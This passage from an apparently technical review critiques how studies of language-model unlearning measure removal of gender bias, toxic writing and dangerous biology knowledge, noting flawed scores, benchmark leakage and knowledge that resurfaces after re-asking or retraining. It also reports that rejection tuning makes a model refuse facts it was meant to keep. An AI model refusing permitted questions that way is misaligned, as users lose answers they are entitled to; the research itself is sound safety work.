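| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, all cases | Profession accuracy, minority cases | Spuriousness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.4% | 89.5% | 86.7% | 0.132 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 99.96% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 0.019 |
| ICUL | 83.6% | 84.4% | 81.4% | 0.185 |
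| SKU | 65.6% | 72.8% | 69.7% | 0.302 |
| MPTune | 61.6% | 99.8% | 98.6% | 0.012 |
| MPSelectTune | 55.6% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 0.011 |

After plain fine-tuning, the model names the correct gender almost every time, yet its spuriousness score is close to the best. SKU is far better at hiding gender but has the worst spuriousness score. Reporting a person's gender is evidently different from using it to guess their profession.

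But SKU's high score is not good evidence that it relies on gender. All the methods share the same two clean models, which get 99.7% and 99.8% of the minority cases right. A method that makes many mistakes about everybody will therefore get a high score even if it treats men and women alike. Had SKU been as accurate on the minority cases as it was overall, it would still have scored

1 − 0.7275 / 0.998 = 0.27.

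Only about 0.03 of its 0.302 comes from doing worse on the minority cases. A simpler measure is the difference between the two profession columns, which is 3.1 points for SKU, 2.0 for plain fine-tuning and 1.1 for MPSelectTune. MPSelectTune is still the best, but by a much smaller margin than in the published scores.

The spuriousness score also followed profession accuracy more closely than gender accuracy in the experiment on the losses. Removing the concept loss raised gender accuracy by 43 points but the spuriousness score only from 0.011 to 0.028. Removing the task loss raised gender accuracy by only 8 points but the spuriousness score to 0.110.

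The absolute value in the formula causes a different problem on ToxicBias, because it penalizes any departure from the clean models' accuracy, even an improvement. With Llama-2, the clean models get 86.6% and 86.1% of the minority cases right, while plain fine-tuning gets 90.7% right and MPSelectTune 88.3%. The formula gives plain fine-tuning a score of 0.050 and MPSelectTune 0.026. Lower is better, so MPSelectTune gets the better score even though it makes more mistakes on the minority cases.

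Nag and colleagues conclude from their scores that training on the worst prompt type removes spurious correlations. With Llama-2, the second stage lowers the score on all four datasets for which they report it. But with Llama-3.1, the score rises slightly on three of the four, including the biographies, where it goes from 0.017 to 0.019. These differences are very small and give little reason to think the second stage changes how much the model uses gender.

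### Competing methods designed for other purposes

ICUL, which changes labels in the prompt, is meant to make a model behave as if it had never trained on a particular record. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it on one to twenty records at a time and compared the results with models trained without those records. A model trained without a certain biography would still predict "female" from the word "she" in it. ICUL could therefore work as intended and still leave gender accuracy high, so its 83.6% on the biographies is unsurprising.

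SKU comes from research on harmful replies. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* uses harmful questions and answers as the forget set. The method trains a model on the harmful answers, then on harmful answers to the wrong questions, while pushing its behaviour on ordinary prompts away from the original model's. Subtracting the resulting changes from the original model should remove the harmful behaviour and preserve the rest.

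It is unclear what would count as the harmful answer in a joint prompt. If it is the whole reply, such as "surgeon, Female", subtracting what the model learned from it would also damage the model's knowledge of professions. That might explain why SKU's profession accuracy with Llama-2 is 17 points below the original model's, but Nag and colleagues do not give enough detail to be sure.

Poor settings could be another reason. With Llama-3.1, SKU reduced MMLU accuracy from 65.0% to 31.9% on the biographies, but only to 60–62% on the other three datasets where it appears. Something probably went wrong in the biography run, and better settings might have made SKU more competitive there.

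The third method that Nag and colleagues compare with MPSelectTune on the biology questions is ELM, which steers a model away from what an expert would write. They call it ECK. Their table lists its accuracy as 32.2% on WMDP-Bio and 61.6% on MMLU, in the columns for Llama-3.1. Gandikota and colleagues published the same two figures for a different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the row is probably copied from their results. If so, MPSelectTune and ELM started from different models, and the ELM model did not answer the questions in pairs.

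That makes MPSelectTune's 2.3-point lead meaningless. ELM produced the larger drop, from 71.3% to 32.2%, compared with 61.3% to 29.9% for MPSelectTune. The paper also states that ELM had lower accuracy on the main task, but its table has no main-task figure for ELM. The comparison omits RMU, the usual baseline for these questions.

### The job title in the biography

De-Arteaga and colleagues removed the opening sentence of each biography because it states the profession. Nag and colleagues print eight biographies, three in a sample prompt and five in a table of predictions, and all eight name the profession in the opening sentence. One, for which the correct answer is "dentist", begins by calling its subject a dentist. These samples suggest that the whole dataset has the same flaw, and the accuracies support that inference. Llama-2 with plain fine-tuning reaches 99.8% accuracy, while the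 classifiers in earlier studies reached about 80% to 85% without the opening sentence.

The model can then predict the profession mostly by copying it from the biography. That removes much of the difficulty in unlearning gender, since a model that can read "nurse" in the text doesn't need gender, or any other clue, to predict it. The low spuriousness scores are therefore unsurprising. A model with strong stereotypes might still label a male nurse correctly when the word "nurse" appears in his biography, but label him a doctor if the opening sentence were missing.

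The flaw may also affect the comparison with older methods that edit BERT's internal vectors. The researchers report a profession accuracy of 79.5% for unedited BERT vectors, very close to what others have found on biographies without the opening sentence. Perhaps the older methods ran on the original task, while MPSelectTune ran on the easier one, where the biographies include the job title. If so, the job title would explain much of MPSelectTune's 22-point lead over KRaM, the best of the older methods. But BERT vectors might instead capture the job title poorly, and the published details aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

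### Training on the biology questions

Li and colleagues do not let unlearning methods use the WMDP-Bio questions. MPSelectTune breaks this rule because its training prompts contain those questions, some with the correct answers as worked examples.

*EvoMU* (2026), an automated search for unlearning objectives, also uses WMDP-Bio questions as its forget set. The questions might be a reasonable source of training data for a company that wants to remove dangerous knowledge, but training on them creates a problem with the benchmark score.

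Nag and colleagues presumably kept some questions aside for testing, but these would still have the same style and topics as the training questions. The model could learn to choose a letter at random whenever the second question in a pair is about viruses or weapons. It would then score 25% on questions it had never seen, and might still retain all its knowledge of viruses.

It would be easy to check whether a model had only learned a rule for the second half of a joint prompt by testing it in the format Li and colleagues use. They ask one question at a time, with no worked examples, and take the letter with the highest probability. A model that had only learned such a rule should do much better in that format. The published scores are averages over the 12 joint prompt types, so they can't show whether this happens.

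The rule also matters for the comparison with ELM, which learns from 5,000 passages of the biology forget set and not from the questions. *SHRED* (2026), a study of unlearning without a retain set, checks how well that forget set covers the test by searching it for the long words in each correct answer. At least one word appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions, but many of the matches were coincidences, since a word like "proteins" appears in almost any collection of biology papers. The study concludes that a substantial share of WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside the forget set. A method that trains on the questions can learn about that material directly, whereas ELM has to generalise to it.

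### The biology pair with three models

Llama-3.1 is the only one of the three models with a clear result on the biology pair. The table shows accuracy before and after MPSelectTune.

| Model | SciQ | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.1% → 24.8% | 19.7% → 25.1% | 43.9% → 24.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.5% → 40.7% | 35.3% → 30.3% | 56.1% → 52.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% → 75.4% | 61.3% → 29.9% | 65.0% → 64.3% |

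Llama-2 starts at or below chance on both questions, so an unlearning method has nothing to remove. Its concept accuracy rises from 19.7% to 25.1% with Nag and colleagues' method, although they write that the method reduces it to near random.

MPSelectTune attributes the low scores to the task being hard for smaller models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral is about as large as Llama-2 and does better. Llama-2's original MMLU score of 43.9% also shows that it can answer four-option questions when they come one at a time. The joint format is probably too hard for it. The format may lower even Llama-3.1's score, since Ashuach and colleagues measured 68.3% for that model on half of the WMDP-Bio questions, 7 points more than it scores here.

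The fall in Llama-2's MMLU score is more serious. It drops to chance, so the model has lost nearly all the ability that MMLU can measure. Plain fine-tuning on the same pairs also lowers the score to about chance (24.6%), so the fine-tuning causes the damage, not the unlearning. Nag and colleagues nonetheless describe MMLU accuracy as stable for all models and methods on this dataset. They also write that Llama-2 stays within 2% of its original MMLU score on the other datasets, but it falls by 8 points on Adult Census.

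### Naming the wrong gender

Five printed predictions show what Nag and colleagues count as successful unlearning. In each, a pronoun reveals the person's gender and the successful model names the other gender. It labels a chiropractor described as "she" as male, and a pastor whose biography mentions "his wife" as female. In the last example, MPTune correctly labels a dentist described as "he" as male, which the researchers count as a failure.

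The researchers picked these examples to illustrate success, so they don't show that the model always reverses the gender. A model that guessed at random would also give many wrong answers, and this Llama-3.1 model gets the gender right 56.6% of the time.

A model can have 50% accuracy, which looks like perfect unlearning, and still reveal gender if its mistakes are not random. Suppose it names the correct gender for half of the people, say those in teaching and nursing, and the opposite gender for everyone else. Anyone who noticed the pattern could recover every person's gender from the model's answers. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) makes a related objection to ICUL, that getting a model to produce incorrect outputs does not amount to true forgetting.

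Averaging over prompt types can hide the same problem. If gender accuracy were 30% with one type and 70% with another, the average would be 50%, although both types would reveal much about gender. This did not happen with Llama-2 on the biographies in the first stage, where the lowest accuracy for any type was 49.6%. But on RT-Gender, Llama-3.1 averaged 49.8% after the second stage, so at least one prompt type must have scored below 50%. Averaging each type's distance from chance instead of its accuracy would stop high and low scores from cancelling out.

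## Other evaluations that span more than one kind of concept

Three other evaluations compare the removal of different kinds of concept. The first covers gender and dangerous biology, the second dangerous knowledge and toxic language, and the third 68 topics with both harmful and harmless uses. In all three, success with one concept did not reliably predict success with another.

### Switching off features for gender and biology

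*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 200 sparse autoencoders, the networks that CRISP uses to split a model's internal vectors into features. It covers seven designs and uses eight measures, most of them closer to practical uses than the usual measure of how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds the original vectors. Two of the eight are removal tests, one with the biographies from Bias in Bios and one with the WMDP-Bio questions.

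For the gender test, the researchers deliberately make a biased classifier. They pick two professions, such as professor and nurse, and train a linear classifier on the model's vectors for male professors and female nurses only. Gender predicts profession perfectly in this training set, so the classifier learns to rely on both. A probe for gender then identifies the autoencoder features that contribute most to predicting it. The researchers set those features to zero and measure how well the biased classifier predicts profession on a balanced set, which also includes female professors and male nurses. The score is

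(A_after − A_before) / (A_best − A_before),

where A_before and A_after are the biased classifier's accuracies before and after the removal, and A_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias.

Suppose the four groups are equally large. The biased classifier gets 95% of the male professors and female nurses right but only 35% of the others, which makes 65% overall. An unbiased classifier gets 95%. With the gender features switched off, the biased classifier gets 92% of the first two groups and 56% of the others, or 74% overall. The score is

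(74 − 65) / (95 − 65) = 0.3,

so the removal recovered 30% of the accuracy that the bias had cost. If it had also wiped out all information about profession, accuracy would have been 50% and the score −0.5.

This test measures whether the classifier uses gender, not whether anyone can still read gender from the vectors. Like the spuriousness score, it depends on people who break the usual pairing. One advantage is that it starts with a classifier that certainly relies on gender, whereas the models Nag and colleagues tested could apparently copy the job title from the biography.

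A method has to remove a concept thoroughly to score well, because setting a few gender features to zero achieves little if dozens of others carry the same information. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, found this with Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Setting 20 features of a single autoencoder to zero gave a score of 0.039 for professors and nurses. When they combined eight autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, the score fell to 0.021, probably because the combination contained several copies of each gender feature and removing 20 features no longer removed every copy. Their best method, which trains each autoencoder on what the previous ones missed, scored 0.066.

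Gadgil and colleagues also point out that A_before and A_best do not depend on the autoencoder. Different autoencoders' scores are therefore comparable when the model and profession pair are the same. Comparing scores across models or pairs is harder, since a 3-point gain gives a score of 0.1 if the bias lowers accuracy by 30 points and 0.3 if it lowers accuracy by 10.

In the biology test, Karvonen and colleagues count how often each feature is active on the WMDP-Bio forget set and on Wikipedia text. They discard features that are too common on Wikipedia and select the 10 or 20 remaining features most common on the forget set. Whenever one of these becomes active, they set it to a large negative value. This can disrupt the model's answers even if most of the features that carry the knowledge are untouched, so the test requires less thoroughness than the gender test.

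The researchers try 16 settings for each autoencoder and check for damage with four MMLU subjects: US history, geography, computer science and human aging. On both MMLU and WMDP-Bio, they count only questions that the original model answers correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, so it starts at 100% on both. This filter lets through few lucky guesses, but questions with hints in the options can still pass. They report the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy among the settings that keep MMLU accuracy above 99%.

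The threshold allows every autoencoder the same amount of damage, which makes the results easy to compare. But a setting that halves WMDP-Bio accuracy does not qualify if MMLU accuracy is 98.9%. The four subjects total only about 700 questions, and a small model answers far fewer than that correctly in every order, so a few wrong answers can decide which settings qualify. The check also omits virology and college biology, where RMU did the most damage, so an autoencoder could get an excellent score by removing all knowledge of virology.

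### Why the two scores do not average

Karvonen and colleagues advise against merging their measures into one number. The measures differ in scale and noise, users have different priorities, and any weights would be arbitrary. Averaging the two removal tests would count recovering a tenth of the accuracy lost to gender bias as equal to losing a tenth of the answers about dangerous biology, and neither test provides a basis for treating them as equal.

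The autoencoders also rank differently on the two tests. The oldest of the seven designs did worse than the others on the gender test but about as well as they did on the biology test. Results also depended on the layer. The biology test showed almost no removal in the last layer the researchers tested in each of two Gemma models, although individual features generally predicted labelled concepts better in later layers.

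Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, report gender and biology scores for three designs. Their own design allows negative feature values, so one feature can stand for "man" when positive and "woman" when negative. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it scored 0.27 on gender and 0.93 on biology. One of the other designs scored 0.22 on gender and 0.90 on biology, and the other scored 0.20 and 0.88.

The biology score of 0.93 is probably the accuracy that remained after the edit. Zhu and colleagues write that they subtracted the original score from 1 so that higher would mean better, but in the original benchmark stronger removal already gives a higher score, so the subtraction would reverse the scale. If 0.93 measured removal, the model would have answered only 7% of the questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. If 0.93 is instead the remaining accuracy, the edit removed very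 little, and the three designs rank in exactly opposite orders on the two tests. Averaging 0.27 and 0.93 would then give an autoencoder a higher score for failing to remove biology.

### The case for separate objectives

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that the training objective should depend on what the model is to forget. They start from earlier research showing that when a model recalls a fact, the relevant information sits mainly at a few positions in the text, such as the name of the subject. These positions stay much the same when developers turn a raw model into an assistant. That research also showed that toxic language comes largely from later layers, and that a model trained to prefer polite answers learns to bypass its toxic components, which remain in place.

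For dangerous knowledge, they adapt RMU. Their forget loss is

L_forget = average over hazardous text of 1 − cos(h_new(t), u),

where h_new(t) is the model's vector for token t, u is a random direction and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The retain loss has the same form, with the original model's vector in place of u. Only the direction of a vector affects these losses, not its length. This is an odd choice given that Li and colleagues had found that CUT, the predecessor of RMU, worked by making vectors longer. A reinforcement learning step adjusts the weight of the retain loss during training.

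For toxicity, they first train a probe at each of nine layers to tell toxic from harmless text. The directions that these probes use differ a lot between layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so a single direction would not describe toxicity throughout the model. The forget loss is

L_forget = average over toxic text of Σ (w_i · h_i)²,

where h_i is the vector of the text's last token at layer i, w_i is the probe's direction there, and the sum runs over the nine layers. The retain loss is the same as for dangerous knowledge.

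The toxicity loss is zero when every w_i · h_i is zero, but toxicity can still be detectable. Suppose w_i · h_i is about 3 for toxic text and −3 for harmless text. Training moves the value for toxic text to 0 while the retain loss holds the value for harmless text near −3, so a new probe could still separate the two.

### Writing toxic text and judging it

Atil and colleagues test the result by giving the model the openings of passages that tend to provoke toxic continuations, then using a separate classifier to rate what it writes. Toxicity is the concept to remove here, whereas in Nag and colleagues' ToxicBias evaluation the model's main task is to judge whether other people's comments are toxic, and the concept to remove is gender.

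Reducing toxic writing can conflict with predicting toxicity well. A model that moderates comments has to recognise insults to delete them. If unlearning gives toxic and harmless text similar internal vectors, the model may write more politely but moderate worse. Conversely, a model that ignores gender when it judges comments could still write insults about women. A fall in toxic writing is therefore no evidence that a method would do well on ToxicBias.

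### Results on four models

Atil and colleagues combine forgetting (U) and general ability (R) in one score, S = U · R. R is MMLU accuracy rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. For dangerous knowledge, U is 1 minus the similarly rescaled WMDP accuracy, and for toxicity, U is 1 minus the measured toxicity. A model that scores 65% on MMLU has an R of 0.53, so perfect forgetting with no loss of general ability would give it an S of only 0.53.

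| Model | Knowledge: original | RMU | New method | Toxicity: original | RMU | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The toxicity method improved the score on all four models, though only Llama gained more than 0.03. The knowledge method improved it on three but scored 0.00 on Llama, almost certainly because MMLU accuracy fell to about chance. The only other way to score zero is to answer every dangerous question correctly. Another variant of RMU scored 0.00 on Mistral. Evidently, these methods can severely damage one model and work on another of similar size.

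RMU's score of 0.29 on Llama, the same as the original model's, looks like a tuning failure. Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for RMU on the same model, and in their results RMU raised the score from 0.20 to 0.40 by the formula above. The two studies are not quite comparable, because Atil and colleagues also removed knowledge of cyberattacks. But a well-tuned RMU might have matched the new method on the other models too.

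The main evidence for separate objectives is that the knowledge objective reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while the toxicity objective reduced it by 6–24%. But the two objectives differ in several ways. The toxicity objective uses directions learned from labelled data instead of a random one, and it acts on nine layers. When the researchers applied it to only one or two layers of Llama, toxicity stayed close to its original level, so the number of layers may explain much of the gap. A nine-layer version of the knowledge objective would have been a useful control, as would the reverse experiment, with learned directions for dangerous biology.

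The toxicity method may also have had an advantage in the test. Its probes were trained on the training data of TRuST, a collection of comments that people had labelled for toxicity, and the classifier that rated the models' writing comes from the same project. RMU did not use those labels.

### A second result on toxic writing

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) also edits internal vectors to reduce toxic writing. Its method, REPO, uses about 24,600 prompts, each with a harmless and a toxic continuation. A small network predicts from each token's vector in the last block of layers which kind of continuation the token came from. The language model is trained to make this prediction fail, while a second loss keeps its word probabilities on harmless text close to the original ones. REPO therefore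 directly trains the vectors for toxic and harmless text to be similar, unlike the nine-layer objective.

The table shows the average toxicity of the model's continuations of passages that tend to provoke toxic text, as rated by Jigsaw's Perspective classifier. DPO and NPO train on the probabilities of continuations and do not target internal vectors. DPO makes the harmless continuation more likely relative to the toxic one, and NPO makes the toxic one less likely.

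| Method | GPT-2 Medium | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.513 | 0.486 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.356 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.439 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.244 |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.215 |

RMU again does poorly on toxicity in most cases, which supports the view that a method for removing dangerous knowledge does not necessarily work on other concepts. Models trained with RMU also tend to produce gibberish after toxic prompts, as they do on biology. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used the same target length for RMU's vectors in every model, so poor tuning may partly explain these results too.

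In other respects, the results fit the argument for separate objectives less well. REPO's small network takes input only from the last block, yet REPO cut toxicity by more than half, so a method does not have to target nine layers. DPO did nearly as well without targeting the internal vectors. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues have not tested their objective on other removals, such as unsafe skills, but they expect it to work because it needs only examples of two kinds to tell apart.

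With a simpler version of REPO's network that could only draw a linear boundary, GPT-2 Small had a toxicity of 0.240 instead of 0.191. Linear erasure of gender is similarly weak against non-linear classifiers. This suggests that some lessons about erasure carry over between very different concepts, even if whole training methods do not.

### Harmful and legitimate uses of the same concept

REPO requires a harmless counterpart for every toxic text. Counterparts are harder to define for dangerous knowledge, because a harmful answer and a legitimate one may use the same facts. Kale and Harris built ConceptGuard from 2,583 such pairs, covering 68 concepts.

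The dataset starts from a public collection of harmful requests and the harmful answers that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, gave to them. GPT-5 labelled each request with a general concept, such as cybersecurity, and left out requests with no plausible legitimate side. Two graduate students merged narrow concepts into broader ones and discarded unclear cases. For each remaining request, GPT-5 wrote a harmless request on the same concept and an answer similar in length and structure to the harmful one. For example, one pair contains a request for a script that steals user data and a question about how to protect such data. The students checked 15% of the harmless texts. The most common concepts are cybersecurity, with 302 pairs, social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), with 219, and disinformation, with 103.

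The researchers first train a model on both halves, the harmful answers and the harmless ones. They then apply an unlearning method with the harmful answers as the forget set and the harmless ones as the retain set. Because they control what the model learns, they can also train a comparison model on the retain set alone, which is impossible for gender. The comparison model approximates the result of perfect unlearning.

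Some of their scores measure how closely the model's text matches the original answers. For the others, a language model rates each answer from 0 to 1, for harmfulness if the request was harmful and for helpfulness if it was harmless. Their main score, contextual separation, is

separation = average helpfulness − average harmfulness.

The table shows these ratings for two of the four models. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, makes the harmful answers less likely. UNDIAL lowers the probabilities the model gives to the harmful words, then trains the model on the adjusted probabilities.

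| Version | Qwen-2.5-3B: help | Harm | Separation | Llama-3.1-8B: help | Harm | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.52 | 0.65 | −0.13 | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
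| UNDIAL | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Trained on harmless half only | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent, the simplest of the four methods, raises the model's loss on the harmful answers, the reverse of ordinary training, while lowering its loss on the harmless ones. It had the lowest harmfulness of the four methods on every model, so a benchmark that tested only harmful requests would rank it first. But on Qwen-2.5-3B its helpfulness was 0.08, compared with 0.64 for the model that was never trained on the harmful answers and was about equally harmless. On all four models, its answers to harmless questions matched the reference texts less closely than the original model's did.

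A likely reason is that the loss on a word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. This loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can keep raising it by making the harmful answers less likely, long after the model has stopped producing them. The harmless answers are on the same concepts and have a similar structure, so they get worse too, even though the model is trained on them at the same time. The other three methods also train to preserve the harmless answers, and two of them kept far more helpfulness on every model, which suggests that the choice of forget loss matters a great deal.

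The harmfulness rating would not have revealed the damage, because the judge is instructed to give incomprehensible text a low score. Separation handles this case better, because a model that writes only gibberish scores about 0 for both harm and help, which makes its separation about 0 too. But a separation of 0.01 is still higher than the −0.13 that Qwen-2.5-3B had before unlearning, so the change in separation can make a ruined model look improved.

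RMU and SimNPO were the best methods overall, but on these two models they reached only about 50% of the separation achieved by the model trained on the harmless half. Results also varied widely between concepts. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts on Qwen-2.5-3B for three of the four methods, but among the three worst on Llama for all four. Kale and Harris conclude that separation depends more on the concept and the model than on the method.

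ConceptGuard leaves out explicit bioterrorism, so it does not test whether a model can lose weapons knowledge and keep ordinary virology. The harmful answers come from GPT-3.5 and the harmless ones from GPT-5, so a method might separate them by style. The harmful and harmless requests also call for partly different knowledge, as with stealing data and protecting it. A harder test would pair requests that need the same facts. The models learned the harmful answers shortly before unlearning them, which may make those answers easier to remove than knowledge from the original training. Kale and Harris state in one place that they averaged three runs and in another that they ran each setting once, so small differences, such as RMU's lead of 0.01 over SimNPO on Qwen-2.5-3B, mean little.

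## Whether a low concept score shows that the concept is gone

A low concept score usually does not show that the concept is gone. On the biology questions, models that seemed to have lost almost all the relevant knowledge have returned to nearly their original score after a little further training. On the gender tasks, the model can get the answer from the text, so a low score mostly reflects how the model answers rather than the knowledge it contains. Researchers have tried to check whether the concept remains by using probes, reworded questions, follow-up questions and retraining.

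### Probes can pick up the wrong feature

A probe that predicts gender from a model's vectors may rely partly on profession, so its success does not by itself show that the vectors contain gender. Kumar and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the gender information alone would let the probe classify everybody correctly. Their proof covers linear probes that seek the widest margin, meaning the dividing line that is as far as possible from the nearest cases. Common training methods tend towards the same line when the cases can be separated without error.

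In an invented example, each biography's vector has only two numbers, one for profession and one for gender. The gender number is larger when the biography has more gendered words.

| Person | Profession number | Gender number |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 |
| Male surgeon | −1 | −1 |
| Female surgeon | −1 | 3 |
| Male nurse | 1 | −3 |

The gender number is positive for both women and negative for both men, so a probe could use it alone, with a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two numbers also gets everybody right, since the sum is 2 for the women and −2 for the men. Its margin is larger, 2/√2 or about 1.41, so training produces this probe instead, and it gives profession as much weight as gender. The table contains every combination of profession and gender, so profession alone would be useless for guessing gender. The probe still uses profession because the two people with the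 weakest gender signal follow the usual pairing.

Suppose an erasure method deletes the direction the probe found, as INLP does. The female nurse and the male surgeon end up with identical vectors, so no classifier can tell their professions apart. A classifier can still read the other two people's genders. A second round would delete that signal too, but would leave nothing of either concept. Deleting only the gender number would have removed gender in one step and left profession intact.

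Kumar and colleagues found similar damage in practice when they applied INLP to classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, which a good method should leave unchanged. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of words like "nobody". INLP reduced it to guessing whenever the task and the concept were correlated in the data. Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. On an artificial dataset, by the time accuracy started to fall, the classifier depended more on the concept than it had at the start.

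A probe's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret. The formula from He and colleagues implies that even after gender is perfectly removed, a probe can beat chance by using profession, which is correlated with gender. But accuracy at the level this correlation allows would not prove that the removal had worked. When Kumar and colleagues trained the contradiction classifier to make a probe fail, the probe's accuracy fell only to about the level expected from correlation alone, and the classifier still relied on the concept.

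Their remedies are the spuriousness score, the check on classifiers that never used the concept, and training on pairs of texts that differ only in the concept. This training requires sufficiently varied pairs. Testing the probe on equal numbers of women and men from each profession, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did, stops it from scoring well by detecting profession alone, but does not guarantee that it relies only on gender, as the four-person example shows. Newer methods such as the autoencoder of Simai and colleagues avoid INLP's particular failure because they do not delete a probe's direction, but researchers still use probes to evaluate them.

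This matters most for the biographies, where profession and gender correlate strongly, and less for the toxic comments. For the biology questions, probes have a more basic limitation because they read the vectors a model computes, not its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes do badly on RMU models, yet people have obtained hazardous answers from these models by prompting.

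### The same fact in another format

In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tested whether forgetting carries over from one kind of question to another. Their benchmark, ORT, tests models on facts about 200 famous people covered in their original training. The formats are plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions and questions answered one character at a time. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer.

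The table shows how much each method reduced that probability in Llama-3-8B. The last column shows the reduction for facts the model was supposed to keep.

| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | One character at a time | Plain question, facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| DPO | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% | 33% |
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
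| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% | 6% |
| ROCR | 71% | 60% | 24% | 29% | 3% |

Rejection tuning trains the model to reply "I don't know" to plain questions about the person. It works best on those questions and hardly at all on multiple choice. It also cuts the probability for facts the model should keep by nearly half, so much of the apparent forgetting is a general tendency to refuse. Gradient ascent and NPO make the text about the person less likely. That suppresses an answer such as "1947", but a multiple-choice question requires only a letter, and the training didn't make the letters less likely.

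The multiple-choice column makes the methods look somewhat worse than they are. If there are four options, a model with no knowledge still gives the right letter a probability of about 25%, so removing the knowledge completely would lower the original 71.5% by only 65% in relative terms. Rejection tuning achieves about a tenth of that reduction, and ROCR, the researchers' own method, achieves less than two fifths.

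ROCR edits a weight matrix so that the model treats one person as another. When asked about Stephen King, the model might answer with facts about Donald Trump. The edit carries over to other formats better than older methods, but the facts about King are presumably still in the weights, since the edit only changes which person the model looks up.

WMDP-Bio contains only multiple-choice questions. A low score is mildly reassuring for a method that trains on ordinary text, because multiple choice was one of the harder formats to suppress in ORT. It is less reassuring for a method that trains on the multiple-choice questions themselves, as MPSelectTune does, because forgetting should be easiest to produce in that format.

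Whether unlearned knowledge seems to have come back can depend on how answers are scored. A researcher can score a multiple-choice answer by the most likely letter or by the option whose full text is most likely. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, retrained models that had unlearned biology and scored them both ways. Accuracy tended to return to its original level when scored by letter but often did not when scored by text, particularly after NPO.

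For the gender tasks, the closest evidence comes from Nag and colleagues, whose worst prompt type still revealed more than the average. But they varied only the examples in the prompt, which is a much weaker test than ORT.

### Asking again

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (March 2026), Pan and Wang let unlearned models answer the WMDP-Bio questions a second time. In one condition, they only asked the model to reconsider. In another, they told it when its first answer was wrong and removed that option.

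The table gives accuracy for Llama-3-8B. The versions of gradient ascent and NPO shown here also trained on harmless text to preserve other abilities.

| Version | First answer | After reconsidering | After removal of a wrong first answer | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 65.5% | 83.1% | 57.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.7% | 48.0% | 75.3% | 26.8% |
| NPO | 25.4% | 52.8% | 70.9% | 30.0% |
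| RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 53.8% | 55.2% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Guessing scores 50% in the third column because a guesser is right the first time on a quarter of the questions and then has a one-in-three chance on the rest:

1/4 + 3/4 · 1/3 = 1/2.

The rise from 25.7% to 75.3% for gradient ascent is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. The second column is more convincing, because asking the model to reconsider gives it no information about the answer, yet accuracy still roughly doubled for gradient ascent and NPO.

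The MMLU column suggests an explanation. Both methods had reduced the model to near chance on every subject, which is not successful unlearning, and these models may have been choosing the same letter almost every time. Zephyr-7B scored 24.67% after NPO in this study, which is 314 of the 1,273 questions. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) reports exactly 314 correct answers for two other ruined models, and the match would be explained if all three models kept choosing the same letter. A model that does this scores about 25% however much biology it knows. Removing that letter, or disrupting the pattern with a second question, reveals the model's knowledge.

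RMU held up much better. Its score did not change when the model reconsidered its answers, and it was only slightly above chance when a wrong option was removed. However, the model stopped responding normally to correction. When told that an answer was wrong, it changed the answer only 18% of the time, while the original model almost always did. Pan and Wang attribute RMU's stability to this rigidity rather than to deeper removal of the concept.

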